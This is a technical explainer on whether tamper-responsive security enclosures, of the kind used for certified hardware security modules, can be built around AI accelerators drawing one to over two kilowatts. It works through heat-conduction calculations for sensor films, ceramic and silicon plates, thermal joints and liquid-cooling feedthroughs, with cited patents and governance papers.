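# Building tamper-responsive enclosures around kilowatt-class AI accelerators

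## What a tamper-responsive enclosure does, and how much heat an AI accelerator makes

A tamper-responsive enclosure is a casing whose sensors detect a break-in and trigger an automatic response, most often erasing the secrets inside. It usually houses a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores cryptographic keys and does calculations with them internally, so the keys never have to leave. Banks, for example, use HSMs to process card PINs. The United States certifies these devices under the FIPS 140 standard, whose highest level for physical security is Level 4. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines.

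Several groups of researchers now want to put the same sort of casing around AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. Heat is the obvious obstacle. A certified security card gives off a little over 20 watts, while the newest accelerators give off up to a hundred times as much.

### How the casing works

A tamper-responsive enclosure protects a circuit board that holds a secret. The closed surface around the board is called the boundary, and the space inside it is the secure volume. Along the boundary runs a sensor mesh, made of fine conductive traces wound so closely that anything coming through the wall must cut or disturb at least one of them. A monitoring circuit inside the secure volume measures the mesh continuously. Petrie and Aarne describe measuring either the electrical resistance of the mesh or the capacitance (the capacity to store charge) of a serpentine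 conductor around the enclosure. A reading outside the expected range counts as an intrusion, meaning an unauthorised physical entry through the boundary, and the monitor triggers the response. Detection and response must both finish before the intruder reaches anything valuable. Petrie and Aarne put the reaction time of active sensing at around a millisecond.

A mesh detects someone breaking through the enclosure wall. Other attacks disturb the electronics from outside with radiation, laser light, extreme temperatures or brief changes in the supply voltage, so designers add sensors for each. Petrie and Aarne also recommend spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't prevent the response by disabling a single part.

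A tamper-responsive enclosure needs a battery because an attacker would naturally start by disconnecting the device, and a monitor without power detects nothing. IBM's documentation for an older security card, *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)*, warns that the batteries keep the card powered even outside a machine, and that removing them incorrectly sets off the tamper sensors and destroys the keys. An attacker therefore gains nothing by taking them out.

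IBM's 4769 card is certified to Level 4. According to IBM (2021), each card leaves the factory with its own device key in battery-backed memory, and it signs test messages with that key to prove that it is genuine and has not been tampered with. If any tamper sensor trips, the card erases the protected memory, including the device key. The card cannot operate without the key, and IBM offers no way to recover it, so an erased card is permanently unusable.

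The drawback of such a severe response is that a false alarm, meaning a tamper response without an intrusion, can trigger it too. For the newer 4770, IBM sets temperature limits that apply from the day of manufacture, −34°C to +60°C in shipping and +5°C to +40°C for the surrounding air in operation. Outside these limits, the sensors can trip and permanently disable the card. IBM ships it in an insulated box with gel packs. An enclosure around a kilowatt heat source will need careful design to keep heat from causing false alarms.

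One variant needs no battery. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns random manufacturing variations into a secret number. If the enclosure's own mesh supplies the variations, damage to the mesh changes the number, and the device can no longer work out its key. Petrie and Aarne caution that working out such a key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a combined design in which the device derives its key from the enclosure at start-up, and the same sensing circuit then switches to active monitoring for as long as the device runs.

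Erasing keys is enough for an HSM, because the keys are what a thief wants. An accelerator's computing power is itself valuable, and the chip might still compute without its keys, so the tamper response may have to disable the chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention deleting a key that the chip needs to start, or calibration constants that its connections depend on. Petrie and Aarne list capacitors that discharge a damaging voltage into the chip, which a third party could add to existing boards. They also list antifuses (tiny one-way switches that would leave the chip inoperable), which the manufacturer has to design in from the start, and a more experimental option, a reactive film on the chip's surface that burns it out.

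Nobody has publicly broken the Level 4 devices on sale in 2025, though researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per device. "Secure" therefore has to mean that each enclosure is expensive to break, because an attacker must open thousands of accelerators to get a useful amount of computing power.

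### Why anyone would want one around an AI chip

One reason to build the enclosure is to prevent theft of the AI model. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. While the model runs, its weights sit in the accelerator's memory, where someone with physical access and the right equipment could reach them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes that accelerators encrypt weights before sending them out, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. This encryption protects the weights in transit, and the enclosure protects them while the chip is using them.

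The other motive is to guard against the chip's owner. Petrie and colleagues would place a small auxiliary processor, called a guarantee processor, in the enclosure beside the accelerator. It could certify to outsiders that a training run stayed under an agreed amount of computation, or certify the chip's approximate location, without revealing anything else about the work. It could also enforce a rule, for instance by refusing to run large jobs without a valid licence. Governments might use such devices to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. The guarantee processor would be of little use if the owner could open the server and bypass it, which the enclosure is meant to prevent. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse, and they want any rule to require the approval of several states.

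O'Gara and colleagues point out that this makes the security problem unusual. Chip security researchers have mostly tried to protect users from attackers, but here the user may be the attacker, with the device in their own building and as much time as they need.

Some uses need only a tamper-evident casing, which shows an inspector afterwards that somebody opened it. Petrie and Aarne judge this sufficient when the aim is to verify past use and the owner fears being caught. It is not sufficient when the aim is to enforce a promise about the future and the owner is willing to break that promise openly, because the owner will already have an unrestricted accelerator by the time the inspector sees the broken seal. That case requires an enclosure that disables the chip as soon as it detects tampering, and it is also the case in which cooling is hardest.

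### Security cards, accelerators and racks in watts

Security cards have always produced little heat. IBM's old 4758 typically used 7.2 W, according to IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)*. For the 4769, IBM gives maximums of 20.13 W on the 12-volt supply and 3.31 W on the 3.3-volt supply, the latter including anything attached to the card's USB port. The total, 23.44 W, is also the maximum IBM lists for the 4770. For both cards, IBM requires air to move over the secure module at 300 feet per minute (about 1.5 metres per second) or more. Since the air passes over the module, the heat evidently leaves through the module's wall, and the air carries it away from the outside.

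Petrie and Aarne put the power draw of NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI accelerator), at up to 1,200 W. NVIDIA's published specifications for its successor, the Rubin GPU, don't include wattage, and the available figures come from analysts. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives up to 2,300 W for Rubin, against 1,000 to 1,400 W for Blackwell chips. According to the analysis, the 1,800 W figure also in circulation is for the same hardware running NVIDIA's Max-Q software profile, which gives the best performance per watt, while 2,300 W is for the Max-P profile, which gives the greatest performance.

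Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* instead describes an increase from an originally announced 1.8 kW to 2.3 kW, and attributes the higher number to the investment bank KeyBanc. The disagreement matters little for enclosure design, because if a software setting lets the accelerator draw 2,300 W, the cooling has to remove that much heat.

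Thermal design power is the heat that an accelerator's cooling must be able to remove in sustained use. NVIDIA defines it as a planning figure and warns that it does not predict how much power a given workload will draw.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 central processors (CPUs). NVIDIA's power-planning guidance uses a thermal design power of 227 kW for the rack at the Max-P setting. Server makers give similar figures. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes liquid cooling for 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for up to 240 kW.

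The range of 190 to 230 kW that press reports often repeat is one analyst's estimate. Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a cloud vendor's guide, attributes both figures to the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who assigned 190 kW to Max-Q and 230 kW to Max-P. The estimate is consistent with the other sources. The two figures differ by about 20%, which is the rise in rack power that Chu and colleagues attribute to the Max-P setting, and the upper one is within 3 kW of NVIDIA's own. A rough calculation from mixed sources shows where the heat arises. Seventy-two GPUs at the analysts' 2,300 W produce about 166 kW, a little under three quarters of NVIDIA's 227 kW. The rest comes from the CPUs, network switches and power conversion.

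| Device | Heat | Multiple of an IBM 4769 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 security card | 7.2 W, typical | 0.3 | IBM |
| IBM 4769 and 4770 security cards | 23.44 W, maximum | 1 | IBM, IBM |
| NVIDIA B200 | up to 1,200 W | 51 | Petrie and Aarne |
| AMD MI455X | about 1,700 W, projected | 73 | Tom's Hardware |
| NVIDIA Rubin, Max-Q | 1,800 W | 77 | Chu and colleagues |
| NVIDIA Rubin, Max-P | 2,300 W | 98 | Chu and colleagues |
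| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, Max-P | 227 kW | about 9,700 | NVIDIA |

Racks do not run at these levels all day. In tests on inference, the work of running a finished model, NVIDIA cut the power it set aside for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 kW to 101 kW without losing throughput. NVIDIA still advises operators to size cooling at the rack for Max-P, because any one rack may need its full power at some moment, and this advice would apply to an enclosure around a rack. An owner could perhaps accept a permanent power cap, and the lost performance, in exchange for a simpler enclosure.

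Power draw is also rising. Walton's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* estimated around 600 kW for a later NVIDIA rack, assuming each GPU would stay in Blackwell's range of 1,000 to 1,400 W, which Rubin already exceeds.

### From watts to degrees

Heat harms a chip by raising its temperature. For a given power, the rise depends on thermal resistance, which is the temperature difference needed to push one watt of heat through a part, in kelvin per watt (K/W). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius. Multiplying the thermal resistance by the power gives the temperature difference across the part.

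A layer of material with a thermal resistance of 0.1 K/W would be 2.3 degrees warmer on its hot side than on its cold side when carrying a security card's 23.44 W, which is a negligible difference. The difference would be 120 degrees with a B200's 1,200 W and 230 degrees with a Rubin GPU's 2,300 W, though the Rubin chip would fail long before the difference reached 230 degrees.

Thermal resistances along a path add up, so each part between chip and coolant uses some of a fixed allowance. NVIDIA specifies coolant at 45°C going into a Vera Rubin rack. If the chip's highest comfortable temperature is 85°C, an illustrative round number and not a published limit, the temperature can drop by 40 degrees along the entire path. At 2,300 W, that allows a total resistance of about 0.017 K/W. With the same assumed limit, a security card in air at 40°C is allowed 1.9 K/W, more than a hundred times as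 much. A sensor layer that is thermally negligible on the card could by itself exceed the accelerator's total allowance several times over.

### The argument that the two cannot be combined

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, call it an outstanding challenge to reconcile tamper protection with the practical needs of top-end accelerators, because cooling and the high-bandwidth connections between chips must cross the enclosure's boundary. O'Gara and colleagues single out cooling as a particular challenge. They note that much of the existing research deals with low-power smart cards and microcontrollers, and that a casing for AI chips must remove their heat without weakening the boundary. Petrie and Aarne say HSM technology would have to be modified for high heat dissipation before it could be reused.

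None of these works sets out a formal argument that the thing cannot be done. The following four steps are a reconstruction of the reasoning that would turn their worry into an impossibility claim:

1. Sensors must cover every path by which someone could reach the chip.
2. The usual sensor layer insulates, so a kilowatt cannot pass through it.
3. The heat must therefore leave through openings in the boundary.
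4. An opening large enough for cooling is large enough for a tool.

It follows that an enclosure around a kilowatt-class accelerator can be cooled or secure, but not both.

That conclusion is stronger than anything the researchers claim. Petrie and colleagues call their proposal technically quite ambitious but are confident that some version of it is feasible. Reuel and colleagues list the matter among open problems, which implies that it might have a solution. The stronger conclusion is still worth testing because each step toward it is plausible on its own, and a designer who rejects it has to say which step is false.

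The claim about coverage is the hardest to give up, because an attacker with unlimited time will find an unguarded path. Petrie and Aarne treat holes in the enclosure as a security risk for this reason. Sensors might cover a path without lying across it, though, for example by measuring how radio waves propagate inside the casing, since a foreign object would disturb the pattern wherever it entered.

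Makers of security cards commonly bury the mesh in resin, which conducts heat poorly. With only 23 W to remove, they have had little reason to do anything else, so the insulation in existing products is weak evidence that a mesh has to insulate. Whether a layer could be thin and conductive enough for a hundred times that power depends on its materials and thicknesses, and can be calculated.

An air grille and a liquid pipe are both planned crossings of the boundary, or feedthroughs, but they differ greatly in size and in what else could pass through them. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a design in which no coolant crosses the boundary. A closed loop of liquid stays inside the secure volume and gives up its heat through an exchanger at the boundary, so cooling again depends on how well the wall conducts heat.

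The last step compares only widths, but a tool also needs a route to something valuable and enough time to travel it before a sensor reacts. Petrie and Aarne propose, so far only on paper, passing the air through a metallised foam that offers no straight line of sight and using radio sensing of the foam's particular shape. They note that tests of a published radio-sensing prototype had used only metallic probes.

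How useful each of these workarounds is depends on where the designer draws the boundary. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries around a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack and a whole data centre. For one accelerator, the choice is whether to put the cooler inside the boundary. If the cooler is inside, the heat in the coolant still has to get out, and the argument about openings applies in full. If the boundary runs between the chip and the cooler, the coolant never enters the secure volume and needs no opening. But all the heat must then pass through the sensor layer, over an area not much larger than the chip.

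## Conducting a kilowatt through the sensor layer

The insulation step in the argument for the impossibility claim is the easiest to check with arithmetic. The resin-covered meshes in today's security cards do insulate, but we can calculate how much heat they, and layers of other materials, could conduct.

### Film, resin and metal

IBM's 2017 patent *Electronic package with heat transfer element(s)* describes the usual construction. The circuit board sits in a thin metal case, which the assembler wraps in a plastic film that serves as the sensor mesh. Both faces of the film carry tracks of carbon-loaded ink. The tracks on one face lie under the gaps on the other, so a hole anywhere should damage at least one of them. The assembler then suspends the wrapped case in an outer copper box and fills the space between with liquid polyurethane, which hardens. The data connection passes out between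 two overlapping edges of the film.

Some products use sensor meshes of this general kind. In *Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology*, Isaacs, Morris and colleagues describe a mesh package that IBM developed with the materials company W. L. Gore for a cryptographic coprocessor. The package meets the physical requirements of Level 4, and they conclude that it is practical to manufacture and lasts in the field.

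Copper conducts heat very well, so the metal layers add little thermal resistance. The film and the resin are the insulators, and the resin is there for security. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, explain that the mesh has to be embedded in several millimetres of resin so that nobody can remove it intact. An attacker who could lift the film cleanly might bypass a small patch of it and open a hole there. By the paper's calculation, shorting out 5 by 5 mm of a 10 by 10 cm mesh changes its resistance by only 0.25%, and the monitor needs at least nine bits of precision to detect the change. A designer who leaves out the resin has to hold the mesh in place some other way.

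### The 30-watt estimate

Götte and Scheuermann also estimated how much heat this construction can conduct. They propose a mesh that spins around the electronics, and they wanted to know what a conventional HSM loses by having a stationary one.

A mesh cannot easily follow the uneven surface of a circuit board, so it has to clear the tallest component. That leaves a gap of a few millimetres above the processor, and the resin adds several more, for a wall about a centimetre thick. For the estimate they counted only 5 mm of it, and they assumed an average heat-conducting epoxy with a thermal conductivity of about 1 W/mK. Thermal conductivity, written *k*, measures how readily a material passes heat, and it gives the thermal resistance of a flat layer directly:

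R = t / (k × A)

Here *t* is the layer's thickness and *A* is the area the heat flows through. For 5 mm of epoxy over a 5 by 5 cm patch, R is 0.005 / (1 × 0.0025), or 2 K/W. If the chip may be 60 degrees hotter than the surrounding air, the epoxy can conduct 30 W. A good processor cooler with its fan running has a resistance of about 0.1 K/W from chip to air, which in theory allows 600 W at the same temperature difference.

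The 30 W figure is close to the 23.44 W maximum of IBM's current cards, though the match is partly luck. Götte and Scheuermann counted only half the wall and left out whatever cools its outer surface, which raised their figure, but they also let the heat out only through a patch not much bigger than the processor, which lowered it. IBM's patent addresses the problem of the small patch. IBM found that components inside the inner case could get undesirably hot, partly because of the resin, and expected the problem to grow with the next generation. Its remedy is to fix metal blocks to the lid of the inner case, one above each hot chip, and fill the remaining gap with a soft heat-conducting material. The heat then spreads across the whole lid before it crosses the film and the resin. At 23.44 W, the temperature drop across 5 mm of the same epoxy is 47 degrees over 25 cm² but only 12 degrees over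 100 cm².

Götte and Scheuermann support their estimate with a performance comparison, which is weaker than the estimate itself. The manufacturer Thales reports about 20,000 signatures a second for one of its best HSMs, while a single laptop processor core produced 36,000 on 2 W. A 2 W core would fit well within a 30 W limit, so heat can't be the main reason that HSM is slower.

### The same formula at a kilowatt

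At 1,000 W, the 5 mm of resin would need a temperature difference of 2,000 degrees, which would put its hot side above the melting point of copper. Master Bond, an adhesive maker, advertises an electrically insulating epoxy with a thermal conductivity of 3.3 to 3.7 W/mK. Even that would need a difference of around 570 degrees, so the resin has to be removed from the heat path altogether.

Designers have already conducted heat through tamper-sensing film in much cooler devices. *System and method for installing a tamper barrier wrap*, a 2006 patent from the postage-meter company Pitney Bowes, describes a circuit board placed face down in an aluminium or zinc case that serves as the heat sink. The chips press against a heat-conducting pad, and only the pad, the tamper film and the film's adhesive separate them from the case. The back of the board is less protected because the film covers it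 only partly in the preferred version, though the patent also allows full coverage.

Immler, Obermaier and colleagues note that tamper sensors come as envelopes or covers. IBM has moved toward covers. Its patent *Tamper-respondent sensors with liquid crystal polymer layers* (Busby, Dangler and colleagues, 2021) describes a sensor glued to the inside of a heat-conducting metal cover, with a second sensor buried in the circuit board underneath. An attacker from outside reaches the metal first and then the film bonded to it, so the cover and adhesive do the resin's job. In a related IBM patent, *Tamper-respondent assembly with protective wrap(s) over tamper-respondent sensor(s)*, the film lies between an inner and an outer case with a protective wrap over it, and the whole assembly conducts heat outward.

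Busby and colleagues also describe replacing conventional polyester film, which is 5 to 6 mils thick (a mil is a thousandth of an inch, about 25 µm), with a crystalline polymer such as the polyimide Kapton, which can be as thin as 2 mils. This shrinks a stack of four sensing layers from about half a millimetre to a quarter of a millimetre. They wanted a film that folds without breaking, and the lower thermal resistance is a side effect.

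The table applies the formula to these layers and to some that conduct heat better. All the temperature differences are calculated for a flat 25 cm² layer with evenly spread heat and exclude the joints on either side.

| Layer | Assumed k (W/mK) | Resistance (K/W) | Difference at 1,000 W | Difference at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin, 5 mm | 1 | 2 | 2,000 K | 4,600 K |
| Four-layer polymer sensor, 250 µm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 500 K | 1,150 K |
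| Polyimide film, 100 µm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 200 K | 460 K |
| Polyimide film, 25 µm | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50 K | 115 K |
| Glass, 0.5 mm | 1 | 0.2 | 200 K | 460 K |
| Alumina, 0.5 mm | 25 | 0.008 | 8 K | 18 K |
| Silicon, 0.5 mm | 120 | 0.0017 | 1.7 K | 3.8 K |
| Aluminium nitride, 0.5 mm | 170 | 0.0012 | 1.2 K | 2.7 K |

The conductivities are typical handbook values, and some are more optimistic than others. Plain polyimide film is often nearer 0.12 W/mK than 0.2, which makes its rows up to 1.7 times worse. Films loaded with ceramic powder reach perhaps 0.5 to 0.8 W/mK. Silicon conducts about 148 W/mK at room temperature, and the table uses a lower value because the layer would be hot. Good commercial aluminium nitride, an electrically insulating ceramic, ranges from about 170 to 200 W/mK.

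At a kilowatt, the temperature drops 50 degrees across the thinnest polyimide in the table, but the whole path from chip to coolant is allowed only about 40. So the claim that the usual sensor layer insulates is correct for polymer films when all the heat must cross them over an area about the size of the chip.

The table also shows that a polyimide layer could be 5 µm thick, and an aluminium nitride plate more than 4 mm thick, for the same 10-degree temperature drop at a kilowatt over 25 cm². A 5 µm foil can't be expected to survive being folded around a circuit board, but a coating that thin is practical on a rigid surface.

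An intermediate option is to run small copper posts through the film, as circuit-board makers routinely do to carry heat through boards. Posts filling 1% of the area of a 100 µm polyimide film would raise its average conductivity to about 4 W/mK and cut the temperature difference at a kilowatt from 200 degrees to about 10. The real difference would be somewhat higher because the heat has to funnel into the posts. With posts 50 µm wide, there would be one roughly every 0.44 mm, and the sensor tracks would have to run between them without leaving gaps that a fine tool could use.

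### Metal through a hole in the mesh

One option is to keep the ordinary mesh and cut a window in it for the heat sink. Klum, Fairchild and colleagues patented such a design for Cram Worldwide in *Heat dissipation for a chip protected by an anti-tamper background* (2015). A projection from the heat sink passes through an opening in the sensor and touches the chip, while the fins stay outside. The opening is about the size of the chip and lies within 5 mm of its surface, so that little room remains around the metal. No sensor crosses the heat path, so the chip cools as well as it would with no enclosure.

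The sensor therefore doesn't cover the area directly above the chip. Klum and colleagues add a pressure switch and a light sensor that erase the data if someone separates the cover from the board, so an attacker can't simply lift off the heat sink. An attacker could still cut down through the metal without breaking the mesh. Another sensor, inside the metal or where it touches the chip, could guard against this, but it would put a layer back into the heat path.

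A gap in the mesh may be tolerable for a device that stores keys. In the paper's example, the keys are in a memory chip that can sit beside the processor and under the mesh. On an accelerator, the owner's target is the processor and the memory packed around it. These parts produce the heat, so the gap would be directly above them.

Other designs have the same problem. *Tamper-resistant electronics system and improved method of manufacturing therefor* (Hurt and Hurt, 2021) describes an enclosure of insulating material with a heat-conducting insert whose surface is shaped like a pyramid, a plateau or part of a sphere. Any tamper protection for the insulating wall would also have to cover the insert.

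### Traces in ceramic, silicon and glass

A sensor that conducts heat needs no window. Electronics makers have long buried wiring in ceramic by printing metal lines on thin unfired sheets, stacking the sheets and firing them into one piece. IBM did this for its mainframes in the 1980s. Clemson University's *Selected Computer Circuitry Cooling Techniques* lists several 1982 papers on IBM's thermal conduction module, a multilayer ceramic package for many chips, cooled by conduction and a water-cooled plate. The water stayed outside the sealed module.

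That is an encouraging precedent for keeping coolant out of the secure volume, but it only partly applies to a sensor. The modules had no tamper detection, and their heat left through the backs of the chips while the wiring ran through the ceramic on the other side. A sensor plate for an accelerator would put the traces on the hot side, where the heat has to flow through the plate.

In principle, aluminium nitride suits this well. It insulates electrically, so the tracks can be embedded in it without a plastic layer. Tracks can't be peeled out of solid ceramic, so it does the job that resin does in a security card, and a brittle plate tends to crack under a drill. It also expands with heat almost as little as silicon does. When a 5 cm part warms by 60 degrees, aluminium nitride grows about 6 µm more than silicon, while copper grows over 40 µm more, which is comparable to the width of a fine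 sensor track. The closer match puts less strain on the tracks and the joint.

The open problem is how fine the tracks can be. Conventional sensors use lines of about 250 µm or more. Busby and colleagues want lines and gaps of 30 to 70 µm, because at that scale any tool now available would have to remove enough of a line for the monitor to detect. Lines in fired ceramic are usually around 100 µm wide. Depositing a thin metal film on the polished surface of a ceramic plate gives much finer lines, but it leaves them on the surface, where they again need a covering.

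Silicon allows far finer tracks than any of these because chipmakers already pattern it routinely. Silicon conducts some electricity, though, so the tracks need an insulating layer, usually silicon dioxide, which conducts heat little better than resin. Five micrometres of it over 25 cm² would add a tolerable temperature drop of about 1.4 degrees at a kilowatt, roughly as much as the half millimetre of silicon underneath.

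A designer could also put the mesh on the accelerator chip itself, without an extra plate. Manufacturers mount such chips face down, so the bare back faces the cooler. *Packaging Techniques for Backside Mesh Connectivity* (2023), a US patent application, places a security mesh on one side of a chip and routes its connection through the package to a terminal on the other side, so the chip can monitor its own back. The mesh would add only a thin layer to the heat path, and no new joint. But a mesh on the processor would leave the memory stacks beside it uncovered, and those hold the model's weights. Each stack would need its own mesh, or one plate would have to cover everything.

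Glass could also supply the tamper response. Busby and colleagues cite two earlier IBM patent applications for packages made with stressed glass, which shatters throughout when something pierces its surface, as a car's side window does, and could break the electronics attached to it. But conducting a kilowatt through half a millimetre of ordinary glass takes a temperature difference of 200 degrees, as much as through the 100 µm plastic film. A package could use stressed glass on its lower-temperature sides and another material between the chip and the cooler.

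The published examples of these approaches are patents, except for the aluminium nitride plate, which is an extrapolation from the material's known properties. The sensor packages with a track record, such as the one Isaacs and colleagues describe, protect devices that draw tens of watts. The calculation shows that a ceramic or silicon layer could conduct the heat, but only attack tests could establish whether its sensor would resist a skilled attacker as well as a certified mesh does.

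### Joints and hot spots

Two solid plates pressed together touch at only a few high points, so assemblers fill the joint with a thermal interface material, a grease, pad or solder that conducts heat. A cooled chip already has at least one such joint, between the chip or its lid and the cold plate, a metal block with internal liquid channels. Inserting a sensor plate there adds another joint.

That extra joint can add a larger temperature drop than the plate. A 50 µm layer of grease with a conductivity of 5 W/mK, a reasonable middle value, adds 4 degrees over 25 cm² at a kilowatt and 9 at 2,300 W, about three times the drop across the aluminium nitride. Together, the plate and joint use 12 of the 40 degrees available on a Rubin-class GPU. If the manufacturer solders the plate on with 100 µm of indium, a soft metal with a conductivity of about 80 W/mK, the joint adds little more than a degree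 and the total is about 4.

The 25 cm² area is also generous. Lithography machines can expose at most about 8.6 cm² at a time, so the processor dies in a two-die GPU cover no more than about 17 cm². The memory stacks around them give off some of the heat, but if all of it had to leave above the processor dies, the figures would rise by nearly half, to roughly 18 degrees with grease and 6 with solder.

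Real chips also heat unevenly. Liu (2026), in *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers*, studies NVIDIA's GB200, which combines a Grace CPU with Blackwell GPUs, and describes temperatures in such mixed packages as strongly non-uniform. Liu's simulations reshape the channels in a cold plate to direct more cooling to the high-power regions. The more a sensor plate separates those channels from the hot spots, the less effective this becomes. Above a spot that gives off twice the average heat per square centimetre, the temperature drop through plate and joint also doubles, to about 24 degrees with grease and 8 with solder on the 25 cm² figures. The drop is smaller if the plate conducts heat well, since some heat spreads sideways inside it, while a polymer film spreads almost none.

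So the joint determines whether the design has a comfortable thermal margin. A soldered ceramic plate uses a tenth of the temperature allowance or a little more, while a greased one could use a third, and more over the hot spots. The owner could compensate in ordinary ways, either by running the chip below full power or by using colder water. Supplying water at 33°C instead of 45°C, for instance, would make up for 12 degrees but require more refrigeration in a warm climate.

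### Spreading the heat first

A larger area reduces the temperature drop just as higher conductivity does, and IBM's metal blocks already use this. With enough area, even a polymer film can pass a kilowatt. If the temperature drop across the film is limited to 10 °C, a 100 µm polyimide film needs 500 cm² to pass 1 kW, a square about 22 cm on a side. At 2,300 W it needs 1,150 cm², or 34 cm on a side. A 25 µm film needs a quarter of those areas, though few would trust a single film that thin as the only sensor.

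Spreading the heat to the edges of such a sheet is difficult, and a solid copper plate does it badly. If a kilowatt enters a copper plate 1 cm thick over the central 25 cm² and leaves evenly over 500 cm², the centre has to be about 60 degrees hotter than the rim, which exceeds the whole temperature allowance. The plate would also weigh about 4.5 kg. In practice, less heat would reach the rim, so the film near the centre would carry far more than an even share of the heat.

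Boiling liquid moves heat sideways much better than copper does. Makers of high-end coolers routinely use vapour chambers, which are flat sealed metal boxes in which a little liquid boils over the hot spot and condenses on the cooler walls. *Tamper-proof electronic packages with two-phase dielectric fluid* (Campbell, David and colleagues, 2018), an IBM patent, uses the whole secure volume in a similar way. An electrically insulating liquid boils at the chip and condenses on the inner surface of the enclosure, so the heat can reach the sensor-lined wall over a large area. The heat still has to conduct through the wall, and the areas above still apply.

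A larger mesh is harder to monitor. Götte and Scheuermann calculated that bypassing a 5 by 5 mm patch would change the resistance of a 100 cm² mesh by 0.25%. On a single 500 cm² mesh, the same bypass would change it by 0.05%, and the reading already drifts with temperature. Busby and colleagues address this in the board beneath their cover by dividing the sensing layers into separate circuits. One of their examples has 68 zones, with 30 in each of two full layers and four in each of two frames. Dividing a 500 cm² mesh into 30 zones would make each about 17 cm², so bypassing the same patch would change one zone's resistance by 1.5%, but this would require more monitoring circuits and connections.

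Spreading the heat suits an enclosure around a whole circuit board better than one around a chip, because a board has spare area. It also lets the designer keep a film that manufacturers know how to make and certifiers know how to judge. But the spreader takes up height and adds weight, and the coldest water has to reach a large plate instead of a small one.

### Between the chip and the cold plate, or outside both

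Petrie and Aarne say that a boundary between the chip and the cold plate must be very thin and very thermally conductive. Their design goals include an enclosure that works with air and liquid cooling and adds little thermal resistance. By the figures above, a polymer film in that position adds too much resistance, but a ceramic plate is acceptable if the joints are good.

Placing the sensor plate beneath the cold plate keeps coolant out of the secure volume, lets a technician replace a leaking cold plate without setting off the tamper response, and lets the data centre keep its usual hoses and fittings. An attacker can remove the cold plate just as easily, which exposes the sensor plate. Because the sensor plate conducts heat straight to the chip, the attacker could heat or chill the chip through it, so the enclosure needs the temperature sensors that certified devices already have.

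Soldering a plate to the chip changes the package, so it requires close cooperation with the manufacturer. Whoever adds the plate has to match the height of every die, keep the clamping pressure even and accept responsibility if a very expensive chip cracks. Petrie and Aarne expect changes at this level to need the manufacturer's help and years of preparation, whereas a third party could fit an outer enclosure to existing hardware. Another benefit they see in the inner position is that the manufacturer can add the protection early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert unprotected chips.

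An inner boundary also protects less of the hardware. The sensor plate covers the top of the package, but the underside carries the power and data contacts, so the mesh has to continue in the circuit board below, much as Busby and colleagues embed theirs. Everything else on the board, including the network hardware, is exposed, so the chip would have to encrypt any data it sends out.

In the outer position, around both the chip and the cold plate, the sensor can be an ordinary film in a cool part of the machine, away from the chip, and thermal limits do not rule it out. The heat still has to cross the boundary, either in flowing coolant or through a wall with enough area.

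Petrie and Aarne would consider using both positions, with a small enclosure around the chip and a larger one around that. They think tampering with the chip's logic inside the small enclosure would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. The larger enclosure would make it harder to bring such equipment close to the chip. The inner sensor layer would then have to conduct all of the chip's heat, and the outer enclosure would still have to let the coolant through.

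## Carrying heat out in liquid

When the chip and its cold plate are both inside the boundary, the coolant has to carry the heat out through the wall or release it at the wall. According to the impossibility argument, heat can leave only through openings, and an opening wide enough for coolant is wide enough for a tool. Liquid cooling is a good test of both claims. A litre of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a litre of air, so the openings can be small.

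### From the chip to the building's water

Most new AI servers use direct-to-chip liquid cooling. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, lists the parts in its specification *Liquid Cooling Cold Plate Requirements*. Liquid enters the server through one hose, flows through the cold plate, and leaves warmer through a second hose. The cold plate often has very narrow channels, which increase the area of metal touching the liquid. Both hoses connect to a manifold, the pipework that distributes the flow among the servers in a rack. The connectors are quick disconnects, and the recommended kind shuts off both ends as it comes apart, so a technician can remove a server without spilling coolant.

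The warm liquid flows from the manifold to a coolant distribution unit, which contains a heat exchanger and often filters. In the exchanger, the servers' coolant passes its heat through metal plates to the building's water without the two liquids mixing. So the industry already routinely moves heat between separate closed loops.

The flow of liquid a chip needs depends on its power and on how much the coolant warms. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, coolant that enters a Rubin system at 45°C leaves it at roughly 55°C. Warming a litre of water by 10 degrees takes about 42 kJ, so a 1 kW chip needs 0.024 litres a second, or 1.4 litres a minute. At a flow speed of 1 m/s, that requires one 5.5 mm bore (24 mm²) for supply and another for return. A 2,300 W chip needs 3.3 litres a minute and 8.4 mm bores. NVIDIA's coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, and this mixture carries a little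 less heat than pure water, so the required flow is about 4% higher.

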